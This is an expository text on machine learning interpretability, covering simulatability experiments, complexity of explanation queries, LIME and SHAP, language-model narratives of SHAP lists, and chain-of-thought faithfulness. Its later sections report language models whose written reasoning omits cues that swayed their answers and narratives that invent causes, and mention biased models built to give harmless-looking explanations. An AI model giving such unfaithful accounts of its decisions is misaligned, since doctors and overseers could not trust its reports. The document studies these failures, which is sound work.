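A model is *simulatable* if a person can predict its output, or work it out by hand, in a reasonable time. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 1,000 people recruited online, all with at least a high-school education. Each person received a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network in random order. The researchers trained the models on invented data with two, three or five inputs, which they labelled only with letters so that nobody could use outside knowledge to guess the answer.

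The tree appeared as a flow chart. The regression and the network appeared as forms, with instructions to multiply each input by a number, write down the result and add up the column. The network's form had one page for each layer. After participants worked out the output, the researchers changed one input slightly and asked for the new output. For the regression and the network, participants could see their earlier sums but had no blanks for redoing them. The correct answer was "yes" half the time, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time on either task.

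The analysis covers the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried to answer correctly.

| Correct answers, out of 930 | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output for the given input | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| Output after a small change | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

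This supports the usual belief that trees are easiest to follow and networks hardest. On the second task, people did no better with the network than by guessing. On the first task, though, the difference between the regression and the network was too small to be reliable. Slack and colleagues suggest that this may be because the two forms looked so similar. If so, part of the tree's advantage may come from the flow chart rather than the tree itself. Even with the tree, nearly a quarter of people got the answer wrong, although it had at most five inputs and they could see every step.

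The researchers hoped that a single number could replace experiments like this one. They counted the operations, meaning comparisons and arithmetic steps, that a computer performs when it runs the model on one input. In their example, a path with five tests takes 17 operations and a path with ten takes 32. They predicted that people would take longer and make more mistakes as the count rose. People did take longer for all the models, and a few spent more than half an hour on a network. Mistakes clearly increased with the count only for trees, perhaps because the counts did not vary much within the regressions or within the networks.

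Slack and colleagues also found that people consistently failed with the largest networks, and suggested that people may struggle with models that take more than about 100 operations. Only networks were that large, so the experiment doesn't show whether the number of operations or the type of model caused the failures. By the counting rule in their example, the four-test path above takes 14 operations, the regression around 25, the network around 700 and the forest 7,000. If 100 is roughly right, a person could work through the path and the regression by hand, but not the network or the forest.

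Working out a model's output by hand has some practical use. Slack and colleagues give the example of a defence lawyer who wants to check that a computer calculated a client's risk score correctly, and to argue about how a small change in the facts would alter it. But a hospital can rerun a network by computer in a fraction of a second, and someone can fill in every blank on the form correctly without knowing what the numbers mean. The researchers therefore treat success at their tasks as necessary but not sufficient to show that people understand a model.

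### How hard the questions are for a computer

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much work a computer, rather than a person, needs to do to answer questions that someone might ask about a decision by each class of model. A class counts as more interpretable if the answers take less work.

We can illustrate the questions with the pneumonia points score, which adds 2 points each for age over 65 and fast breathing, adds 3 for low blood pressure, and subtracts 2 for asthma. Our patient's total is 2, which is below the high-risk threshold of 3.

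- *What is the smallest change that would flip the result?* One change is enough, namely removing the asthma.
- *What is the smallest sufficient reason?* A sufficient reason is a set of input values that fixes the output whatever the other inputs are. Asthma and normal blood pressure together form one, because the total can then never exceed 2. Neither is enough alone.
- *How many cases get a certain result?* If we know only that a patient has asthma, there are eight possible combinations of the other three inputs, and three of them give high risk.

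Anyone can answer these questions on paper for a model with four inputs, but the researchers asked what happens as models grow. In the table, "easy" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, so doubling the size might multiply the time by four or eight. "Hard" means no known method can guarantee that limit for every model in the class.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
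|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips the output | easy | easy | hard |
| Whether a given set of values is a sufficient reason | easy | easy | hard |
| Smallest sufficient reason | hard | easy | harder still |
| Number of cases with a given output | easy | hard | hard |

Networks rank last or tie for last on every question. They alone are in the hardest category for finding the smallest sufficient reason, because a computer has to search through many candidate sets and even checking one is hard. Barceló and colleagues also proved, under a further assumption, that in networks with limited precision the smallest change is harder to find with 36 layers than with 6.

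Whether a tree or a linear model is easier to analyse depends on the question. To find the smallest sufficient reason in a linear model, a computer can rank the patient's values by how strongly they push towards the result, then fix the strongest ones until the rest cannot reverse it. In the pneumonia score, it would fix normal blood pressure, then asthma, and stop. No such shortcut works for every tree, because the importance of one test depends on the others. Counting cases is easier with a tree, because a computer can count those at each leaf and add them up, whereas in a linear model very many combinations of inputs can lead to similar totals.

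A regulator who wanted to rank trees against linear models would therefore first have to decide which question matters most. Linear models rank higher if doctors need the shortest reason for a decision about one patient, while trees rank higher if the regulator wants to know what share of asthmatics a model would send home.

These results describe the worst case, and real models are often easier. Counting is hard for linear models only when the weights have many digits. The total in the pneumonia score always lies between −2 and 7, so a computer can tabulate how many combinations lead to each total. The same method works for any score with small whole-number points. Barceló and colleagues note that computers can efficiently approximate the count for a linear model but, under standard assumptions, not for a network.

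They do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and they point out that their ranking depends on the questions chosen. The list of questions is also incomplete. A later survey, *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026), covers explanations of how changes to the input affect the output. It concludes that the difficulty of computing these explanations varies greatly with the model and the type of explanation, and is unknown in many cases.

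### What happens when models vote

Combining models can make their decisions harder to explain, and how much harder depends on the type of model. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied ensembles of trees, of linear models and of networks. With no limit on the number of models, every question in the table above becomes hard for an ensemble of trees or of linear models, even if each model is tiny. A company therefore cannot solve the problem by shrinking the individual trees.

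Two linear models can be hard to analyze together, even when each is easy to read. Suppose two scores use the same weights. One flags a patient whose total is at least some target number, the other flags a patient whose total is at most that number, and the hospital acts only if both flag the patient. The hospital then acts only when the total is exactly the target. To find out whether this could ever happen, a computer has to work out whether some combination of the weights adds up to the target, which is a well-known hard problem when the weights have many digits. The difficulty goes away for two hospital scores with small whole-number points, because a computer can list every possible pair of totals.

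Small ensembles of trees are much easier. The methods that Bassan and colleagues describe go through combinations of leaves, taking one leaf from each tree. Compare two ensembles that each have 480 leaves:

| | 3 trees with 160 leaves each | 30 trees with 16 leaves each |
|---|---|---|
| Decision complexity | 957 | 930 |
| Combinations of leaves | about 4 million | about 10³⁶ |

The two ensembles have almost the same decision complexity, with the 30 small trees slightly simpler. But the 3 large trees are far better for anyone who wants a computer to check a claim about the ensemble, because a computer can run through their 4 million combinations in moments and could never get through the small trees' 10³⁶. The researchers advise people who need explanations to prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is an exception, since it is already hard for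 one tree.

Limiting how many neural networks vote on a decision does not make the decision easier to explain. A computer can quickly rewrite several voting networks as one larger network, so explaining a single network is already as hard as explaining a group of them.

All these rankings assume that no fast method exists for certain problems, which nobody has proved. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted a related assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, by publishing a faster algorithm for a standard logic problem called 3-SAT. The refutation came with a machine-checked proof, as computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), and Anthropic published its own algorithm the same month. The rankings still hold because the new algorithms take longer than any fixed power of the problem's size, so no "hard" entry in the table becomes "easy". The results on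 small ensembles of trees also depend on an assumption known as FPT ≠ W[1], which implies, roughly, that the power in the running time must rise with the number of trees. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, uses this assumption to recover many of the results previously derived from the exponential time hypothesis.

### When a tree's own path misleads

Decision trees do well on most of these measures, and people usually take the path through a tree as the explanation of its output. But even a correct path can give the wrong idea of why a patient got a certain result.

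Suppose a decision tree admits patients who have either a fever or low oxygen. It tests for fever first, and tests for low oxygen only if there is no fever. A patient with low oxygen and no fever follows the path "no fever, low oxygen, admit". The path accurately records the tree's steps, but low oxygen was enough by itself. A doctor who reads the path might think that the *absence* of fever counted towards admission, or that the result would change if the patient's temperature went up.

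Testing oxygen first would only move the problem to patients with a fever and normal oxygen. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) proved in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that the problem can be unavoidable and can grow with the number of inputs. If any one of 20 warning signs is enough for admission, every tree that follows the rule has a path with 20 conditions, 19 of which require a sign to be absent, even though the last condition alone is enough for admission.

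They then measured how often this happens in practice, using 67 public datasets and two programs that build trees, one of which is designed specifically to produce interpretable trees. On average, 32.1% of paths had at least one unnecessary condition with one program, and 46.9% with the other. In published examples of "optimal sparse" trees, which researchers make as small as possible so that people can read them, the share was between 55% and 75%. The team also checked 24 trees from textbooks and research papers, and every one had at least one such path. In a tree from a medical application, 13 of the 20 paths had at least one unnecessary condition.

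Most of the trees were shallow, and a doctor can probably cope with one unnecessary condition out of four. Large trees are a bigger problem. In a tree for thyroid disease, one path had a length of 40, although five or six inputs were enough to determine the result.

A computer can remove the surplus conditions quickly. It drops each condition on the path in turn and checks whether the patient could now reach a leaf with a different answer. If so, it puts the condition back. In the fever example, dropping "no fever" changes nothing, because every patient with low oxygen is admitted. Dropping "low oxygen" would let some patients go home, so that condition stays. For the trees in the study, this took well under a second per tree on average.

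The quick method guarantees only that nothing more can be removed from the reason it finds. A different, shorter reason might exist, so the method doesn't contradict the result that the smallest sufficient reason in a tree is hard to find. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) still treats that result as established. For a doctor, a reason with nothing unnecessary in it is probably good enough.

A single decision can also have many equally good reasons. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) describes trees in which one case has very many shortest reasons. One such tree has only 19 tests, but one case has 512 shortest reasons, each with ten conditions. Whoever writes the explanation has to choose among them, and could choose one that leaves out a sensitive input such as the patient's race or postcode. An assessor should therefore check whether a sensitive input appears in any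 of the shortest reasons, not just the one shown.

Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means that their paths give short explanations, and that trees also need explaining before anyone uses them where safety is at stake. The first conclusion depends on equating interpretability with shortness, which is only one way to see it. An accident investigator who needs to know what the software did, step by step, wants the full path with "no fever" included, while a doctor who needs to know what the result depended on wants the reduced version. A good record would keep both and label them clearly.

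### Allowing some classes and forbidding others

The simplest rule a regulator could write would be a list that allows decision trees and linear scores in life-and-death decisions and forbids ensembles, neural networks and language models. Izza and colleagues note that some researchers already recommend decision trees and similar models for high-risk uses.

Under such a rule, an inspector could check most products in minutes, and companies would know in advance what they may build. The experiment by Slack and colleagues also gives the rule some support, at least for very small models. But the rule would allow models that nobody can follow, such as the tree with 5,101 nodes or a regression with 10,000 variables.

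Companies could also get around the rule easily. Any model with 20 yes-or-no inputs can be converted into a decision tree that tests the inputs one after another. The tree could need as many as 1,048,576 leaves, but it would give every patient the same result as the forbidden network it came from. Companies could also use a network to produce one of the inputs to a permitted model. For example, a points score might have four lines, one of which gives 3 points if "image analysis suggests pneumonia". The score is linear and fits on a card, but the decision may depend mostly on a network that the card does not describe. To close this gap, the rule would have to cover everything that produces the inputs.

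At the same time, the rule would forbid some models that people can check completely, such as the toy pneumonia network. It would also forbid an ensemble of three small trees, although a computer can quickly answer most questions about such an ensemble.

The rule would probably reduce accuracy somewhat. Jo and colleagues compared decision trees at most three tests deep with the best complex models, holding both to the same standard of fairness between groups, and found that the trees were about 4.2 percentage points less accurate. If the same gap applied to triage, 42 more patients in every 1,000 would get a wrong result. Their data covered reoffending, income and credit, so the gap may be very different in a hospital. Test accuracy can also overstate how well a complex model would perform in practice, as it probably did with Caruana's pneumonia network.

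A list of allowed model classes that excludes language models effectively bans automating the tasks that need them. A small decision tree can't read a free-text admission note, so a hospital following the rule would need staff to read the note and enter the facts by hand. That might be the right choice for deciding who gets a ventilator. It is harder to defend for software that searches thousands of notes for overlooked patients, because the alternative may be that nobody reads the notes.

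A model's class also doesn't show whether its contents are sound. The asthma rule appeared in a model made of readable rules, and the UK's liver score is a set of regressions, so both models would be on the allowed list.

A regulator could improve the list by adding requirements. For example, it could limit the number of tests on any path, require every input to be something a doctor can check at the bedside, and require the software to remove unnecessary conditions from the reasons it displays. Each requirement would also make the class matter less, since some small ensembles and networks could meet the same requirements. The class would still help the regulator decide what evidence to ask for. The maker of a four-test tree could hand over the tree itself, while the maker of a large network would have to supply a separate explanation and show that it matches what the network does.

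## Testing explanations produced after the fact

A tree ensemble or neural network that predicts a patient's risk outputs a number without reasons. The maker has to run a second method on the model to get a decision narrative. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, produce a list of inputs with a weight for each, and some developers now have a language model turn that list into prose. An assessor therefore has to check whether the list matches the model and whether any prose matches the list.

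### LIME: a simple copy of the model near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which builds a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box around a single case. For one patient, it works like this:

1. Make several thousand altered copies of the patient's record, each with some details removed.
2. Run the black box on every copy and store the outputs.
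3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is its distance from the real record and *σ* sets how quickly the weight shrinks with distance.
4. Fit a linear score to the weighted results, using only a few inputs.

The points in that linear score are the explanation. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the lack of fatigue as evidence against it.

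LIME can expose faults like the asthma rule. Ribeiro and his co-authors trained a model to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The model was right on 94% of test messages, but LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

If the black box's output is strongly nonlinear even for cases very similar to the patient's, no linear score can imitate it well. The maker can measure how well the score fits the altered copies, and an assessor should ask for that figure. The copies are altered at random, so a second run can give different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) was an early warning about this uncertainty.

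### SHAP: sharing out the difference

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players are the model's inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for this patient and a reference output. SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages each input's changes over every possible order.

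The toy pneumonia network gives our patient a risk of 0.70. It gives the reference patient, who is under 65 and has no asthma, a risk of 0.65. To simplify the calculation, we hold fast breathing and normal blood pressure fixed and attribute the difference in risk to age and asthma.

| Order | Risk at each step | Effect of age | Effect of asthma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age first | 0.65 → 0.85 → 0.70 | +0.20 | −0.15 |
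| Asthma first | 0.65 → 0.45 → 0.70 | +0.25 | −0.20 |
| Average | | +0.225 | −0.175 |

The two averages add up to 0.05, which is the difference between 0.70 and 0.65. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They showed that only Shapley values combine it with two other properties: an absent input gets no weight, and an input's weight never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. With many inputs there are too many orders to try, so programs usually estimate the averages from a sample. For tree ensembles, a faster method gives exact values.

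The weights depend on the reference patient. If the reference patient were under 65 but had asthma, asthma would get a weight of zero and age would get +0.25. Both calculations are correct, but a reader of the second might think that asthma made no difference, even though removing it would keep this patient in hospital. In practice, the reference is often an average over many patients, and someone still has to choose them.

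Someone also has to decide what it means for an input to be absent. Suppose the network has an input for inhalers but doesn't use it. One version of SHAP fills in absent inputs at random and gives the inhaler no weight. Another estimates them from the inputs that are present. Since a patient with an inhaler probably has asthma, this version gives the inhaler some of asthma's weight. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) concludes that every method of this kind depends on such choices, and that anyone who publishes the weights should publish the choices too.

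### Why weighted factors are not yet reasons

For the pneumonia points score, a list of weights is the decision path, because the model only adds them up. Other models combine their inputs in ways that a list doesn't show. Suppose one hospital's decision tree admits patients who have a fever *or* low oxygen, and another's admits only patients who have *both*. Both trees admit a patient with both signs, and SHAP, using a healthy patient as the reference, gives fever 0.5 and low oxygen 0.5 in each case. But if the fever goes away, the first tree still admits the patient and the second doesn't.

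To turn the list of factors into a reason, someone has to add how they combine, for example "either sign is enough". Merry and colleagues require compositional coverage, which would include this. Mittelstadt adds that a local approximation is accurate only for a "slice" of the model, and that making the approximation simpler or more informative tends to shrink the slice.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that the problem is general. Their theorem covers methods, such as SHAP, that meet two conditions. The weights add up to the difference between the model's output and the reference output, and when a model adds separate effects, each input gets the weight it would have alone.

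Suppose a doctor uses the weights to work out whether slightly faster breathing would raise or lower this patient's risk. For any rule the doctor might use to read them, the theorem gives:

guaranteed success rate when the risk rises + guaranteed success rate when it falls ≤ 1

A doctor who ignored the weights and tossed a coin would reach 1. The weights may not help the doctor do better. Suppose a network's only input is breathing rate. A patient who breathes 30 times a minute has a risk of 0.70, and the average risk among reference patients is 0.50, so the weight for breathing has to be +0.20, the difference between the two. The weight would be the same whether the risk is still rising steadily at 30 breaths or peaked at 28 and is already falling.

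The theorem applies to inputs that can take many values and to model classes flexible enough to contain such cases, which includes most neural networks. Linear models are an exception because their weights reveal the effect of a change. Since the theorem concerns the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP was close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

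The experiments are from 2022, but the theorem still stands and affects how people should use these lists. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose authors took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival, which is an unsafe inference. The EU's highest court wants people to learn how far different data would have changed their result, and a company can answer that more reliably by rerunning the model with the changed data than by sending a SHAP list.

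### Turning the list into prose

Few patients know what to do with "asthma −0.175", so developers have begun to give such lists to a language model and ask for a readable account. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested five language models on this task. Random forests had made 400 unfavourable predictions about credit, promotion, schooling and law school admission. Each language model received the person's data and the three factors with the largest SHAP weights. Another language model then extracted the claims from each text without seeing the list, and the researchers compared them with the list on three measures:

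- *rank accuracy*: whether the factors appear in the right order of importance
- *sign accuracy*: whether each factor pushed the result in the direction the text claims
- *value accuracy*: whether the text states the person's own data correctly, such as a loan period of 48 months

| | Rank | Sign | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4% | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 94.4% | 99.8% |
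| Mistral Large | 80.5% | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 72.8% | 76.2% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72.5% | 71.2% | 95.5% |

In 86% of the sign errors, the text presented a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the bad result. The researchers call such statements plausible falsehoods. In the German credit data, for instance, a "critical" credit history counted in the applicant's favour. GPT-4o mini never correctly described this or two similarly counterintuitive effects, and even the two best models did so only 80–94% of the time. Some models also invented causes, telling students that poor health had affected their result, although the random forest had never used health and their instructions included this fact.

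This is a serious problem for medicine because the asthma rule is surprising in the same way. A language model that "corrected" it to "asthma raised the risk" would remove the clue that led Caruana's team to the fault. Newer models probably make fewer of these errors, but an assessor should still test them on factors that push in an unexpected direction, because a good average can hide these failures.

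In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) had one program list the errors in each text and a language model rewrite it. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this automatic correction reduced the number of unfaithful texts from 30 in 100 to 6 and then 3. When they added an agent to improve the style, rank accuracy fell on four of the five datasets. Their scoring counts a value as correct if the text never states it, whereas Van den Bulck and colleagues leave such values out of the calculation. A text that states no values can therefore get a perfect value score under the first rule and no score under the second.

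None of the three measures checks the size of a factor's effect. A text could call the largest factor "slight" and still score 100%. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system for writing clinical explanations, comes a little closer by measuring the share of total SHAP weight held by the factors in the text, which was 94%. Its texts also scored 0.807 on criteria such as how much sense they made to a reader, against 0.558 for the raw SHAP values, but a false text could score well on those criteria. An assessor could check size by asking readers to estimate each factor's share from the text alone and comparing their answers with the list.

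He and Martens assume that the SHAP list is faithful to the model. If it isn't, a text can match the list perfectly and still misdescribe the model. When a language model explains its own answer, there is no list to compare the explanation with.

### Tests of the list against the model

An assessor with access to the model can run four tests.

| Test | What the assessor does | What failure looks like |
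|---|---|---|
| Remove the cited factors | Replaces them with neutral values and runs the model again | The output barely moves, or moves no more than when random factors go |
| Randomise the model | Replaces the trained weights with random numbers and explains the same case again | The explanation stays much the same |
| Compare methods | Explains one case with several methods | The top factors differ, or one factor has opposite signs |
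| Search for counterexamples | Treats the explanation as a claim and looks for cases that break it | The assessor finds one |

Researchers usually score the removal test with two measures, both of which appear in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025). A good explanation should score high on *comprehensiveness*, the drop in the model's confidence when the cited factors are removed, and low on *sufficiency*, the drop when only those factors are kept.

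Removing the cited factors can create a patient who could not exist, such as one with an asthma inhaler, repeated asthma attacks and no asthma. The model's output for such a patient may mean little. An older variant of the test avoids this by retraining the model without the cited factors. But the retrained model might relearn the asthma pattern from the inhaler and stay accurate, even though the original model had relied on asthma.

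*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a related test on features inside a language model. The researchers altered 116 features directly and compared the effects with SHAP's weights. The correlation for importance was modest, at 0.26 to 0.28, and they found no reliable match for the direction of the effects. SHAP might therefore identify roughly the right features but get the direction of their effects wrong.

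Asking a language model to judge faithfulness is not a good substitute for these tests. In *XAI-Arena* (2026), language models' ratings of faithfulness had a correlation of only −0.127 with a removal test. The ratings were much more closely related to how stable an explanation was, even though a false explanation can also be stable.

Randomising the model catches explanations that depend only on the input. If a method highlights the same outline of the lungs on an X-ray for a trained network and for one that has learned nothing, the outline tells us nothing about what the trained network learned, even though it may look convincing. Passing this test shows only that the explanation depends on the model in some way.

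Explanation methods often disagree about the same case. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied six methods to a neural network that predicted a defendant's risk score from seven inputs. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rankings of the inputs were negatively correlated in multiple cases, so what one method ranked high the other tended to rank low. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top-ranked words. On images, however, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 had met such disagreements at work. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people either resolved disagreements by arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve them.

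Later work has made it easier to interpret disagreements between methods. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to the methods' hidden choices, so an assessor should first give both methods the same reference. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compares the effect of recoding one input, such as replacing a number with bands, with each method's random variation. An assessor can similarly run each method several times and count two methods as disagreeing only if their results differ by more than repeated runs of the same method do. Two methods that agree may still both be wrong, because they can share a mistaken assumption.

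Searching for counterexamples gives the clearest result. Suppose the narrative for our patient is "The patient went home because blood pressure was normal." The assessor looks for someone with normal blood pressure whom the network would keep in hospital, and finds one by removing asthma from our patient's record, so the claim is false as it stands. The claim "Asthma and normal blood pressure were enough" passes this test, because the network sends home all four kinds of patient who have both.

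Larger models need a longer search. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which a model responds to any of ten inputs, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, assuming that the output never changes faster than the inputs do. Their formula for a single input gives 92% after five runs. The number of runs needed therefore rises very steeply with the number of inputs, although 20,000 runs of a typical risk model still take little time.

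A maker can also design a model so that its explanations hide a factor. Researchers have shown that a biased model can produce harmless-looking LIME and SHAP explanations. An assessor should therefore not rely on explanations that the maker supplies. It is safer to change the suspect factor in real records and run the model exactly as the hospital would.

### When several hidden causes fit the same records

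An explanation can pass all these tests and still not tell a doctor why asthmatics with pneumonia died less often. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared the SHAP lists of different models that made the same prediction about the same case. Across 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a rank correlation below 0.5, and on most of the datasets 76.8% of pairs differed on at least one of the top three factors. In a further experiment, the share of pairs below 0.5 depended on the model class:

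| Models compared | Pairs with a rank correlation below 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Two linear models | 6.7% |
| Two tree ensembles | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 34.4% |
| Models of different classes | 40–49% |

For some defendants whom every model rated high-risk, the main factor was earlier convictions in a tree ensemble and age in a regression. Each explanation may be faithful to its own model, but neither can establish what makes a defendant likely to reoffend.

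Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, explain why better models would not settle such questions. Let *o* stand for everything in the records and *z* for a hidden cause. Anyone can propose a link *q*(*z* | *o*), meaning how likely each hidden cause is given the records. The combined account is then:

*p*(*o*, *z*) = *p*(*o*) × *q*(*z* | *o*)

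Adding this up over all the hidden causes gives *p*(*o*) again, whichever link someone proposed. Every such account therefore fits the records equally well, and the records cannot show which one is true.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatics with pneumonia die, compared with 10% of other patients. Perhaps asthmatics have milder pneumonia, and 5% would die wherever they were treated. Or perhaps 15% would die at home, and early intensive care brings this down to 5%. Both accounts fit the records, but sending asthmatics home would add no deaths under the first and would triple their death rate under the second. More records of the same kind would not show which account is right. Records of how soon each patient was treated might, and so might a justified assumption from medical knowledge. If some uncertainty remains, Mukundan and colleagues would ask whether the decision is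 acceptable across the whole range of possible death rates, which here goes up to 15%.

The argument applies to claims about hidden traits and mechanisms in the world. It doesn't apply to forecasts or to accounts of the model's own calculation:

| Claim | Does the argument apply? | What would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| "Asthma lowered this patient's score" | No | Running the model without the asthma |
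| "About 5% of asthmatics die under usual care" | No | New records from similar hospitals |
| "Asthma protects people from pneumonia" | Yes | Data on treatment, or a suitable study |
| "This applicant lacks diligence", inferred from a forecast that she will leave the job early | Yes | Separate evidence that the score measures diligence |

Similarly, an assessor who cannot look inside a model cannot confirm which steps it followed. Two decision trees can give every patient the same result even if one tests for fever first and the other tests for low oxygen first. By running the trees, the assessor can learn which inputs affect the result, but not the order of the tests. A maker who wants to claim that a model followed particular steps therefore has to give the assessor access to the model's internal workings.

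## Testing the reasoning that language models write

Unlike a tree ensemble, a language model can write an explanation of its decision along with its answer, at any length the user wants. The explanation is always there and nearly always sounds reasonable, so neither its existence nor its quality is evidence that it accurately describes how the model decided. Researchers often present this written reasoning as a way to interpret the model anyway. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that, among a year's papers that used written reasoning, 38% of those on medical AI (16 of 42) and 63% of those on autonomous systems (17 of 27) did so.

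### Text before the answer and text after it

For our pneumonia patient, a language model might write a paragraph of reasons first and end with "treat at home". Or it might write "treat at home" straight away and write the same paragraph only when a doctor asks why. The doctor reads the same words in both cases, but the written reasons could have affected the decision only in the first.

A language model generates each new fragment of text based on the text before it, so the reasoning it writes can influence its verdict only if the reasoning comes first. Reasoning written after the verdict is at best a correct reconstruction, and it may be no better than the reasons people give when they misreport the causes of their own choices.

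Even the earlier paragraph may not have influenced the verdict. The admission note is still part of the model's input when it writes the verdict, so the model can base the verdict directly on the note. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains how a 2023 experiment ruled out the naive picture, in which the question affects the answer only through the reasoning.

An examiner can test the reasoning a model writes before its verdict by deleting or falsifying some of the steps, having the model continue from the altered version, and seeing whether the verdict changes. This is impossible with a justification written after the verdict, so the examiner has to change the patient's record instead and check whether the stated reasons predict what the model does next.

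### The hint test

The best-known test plants an influence and then looks for it in the text:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the answer that the cue pointed to.
4. Count how many of the reasoning texts in those cases mention the cue.

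If the cue changes 40 answers and 10 of the 40 texts mention it, the score is 25%. The examiner knows one true cause of most switches without looking inside the model. A few switches will happen by chance, so it's worth asking the original question several times.

Turpin and colleagues used this approach in 2023. They gave language models reasoning puzzles with an added cue, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written explanations did not mention the cues.

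In 2025 Anthropic tested two models trained to write long reasoning before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the reasoning mentioned the cue in 25% of the relevant cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The texts that left the cue out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a doctor can't assume that a long explanation is complete. Further training that rewarded correct answers improved the scores only modestly before the gains levelled off.

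Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, with 498 questions and six kinds of cue. The cues changed 10,276 answers, and another language model judged whether each text showed that the answer depended on the cue. Overall 69.7% did, from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Larger models did not reliably score higher. The kind of cue made a big difference:

| Cue | Texts that acknowledged it |
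|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in a previous conversation" | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden data tags give this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone broke into the answer key and found this | 79.4% |

The top two cues are the most likely to appear in a patient's record. A consultant may have written "probably viral" in the notes, and the same software may have assessed the patient the day before. An average over all five cues would make the model look safer for this use than it is, because it would include cues such as a stolen answer key, which would not appear in a medical record.

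The scores also depend heavily on the test method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his cues were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition, and that the model may have changed between the tests. He also scored the same texts by a second method, which passed any text containing certain keywords and sent only the rest to a panel of language models. The score on the professor cue rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. Many texts apparently mentioned the professor without making clear that the answer was based on the professor's opinion. A vendor who reports "97% faithful" should therefore have to disclose the wording of the cues and the scoring rule.

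The final answer shown to the user may disclose less than the full reasoning. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the cue, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the final answers may have omitted the cue because they were summaries and nobody had asked for a list of influences. Either way, a doctor who sees only the final answer may not learn of the cue, so an assessor should test the text shown on the screen as well as the full reasoning.

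*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a text that omits the cue may be incomplete rather than false. This is fair, since every short account leaves something out, and a text that omits the professor may still describe real steps. But a doctor who reads "blood pressure is normal and the patient is stable" can't tell whether the model also relied on asthma, and in Caruana's case that reliance was the problem. An assessor could list in advance the factors that an account must mention whenever they change the verdict.

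Critics also say that planted cues are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a check that needs no cue. The examiner asks two questions that cannot both have the same answer and checks whether the model gives the same answer to both, with different reasoning each time. For example, an assessor could ask "Is patient A sicker than patient B?" and then "Is patient B sicker than patient A?" If the model answers "yes" both times, citing age in one explanation and breathing in the other, at least one of those arguments did not determine the answer. Models trained to write long reasoning generally did better on such checks but were still not entirely faithful.

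### Tests on medical questions

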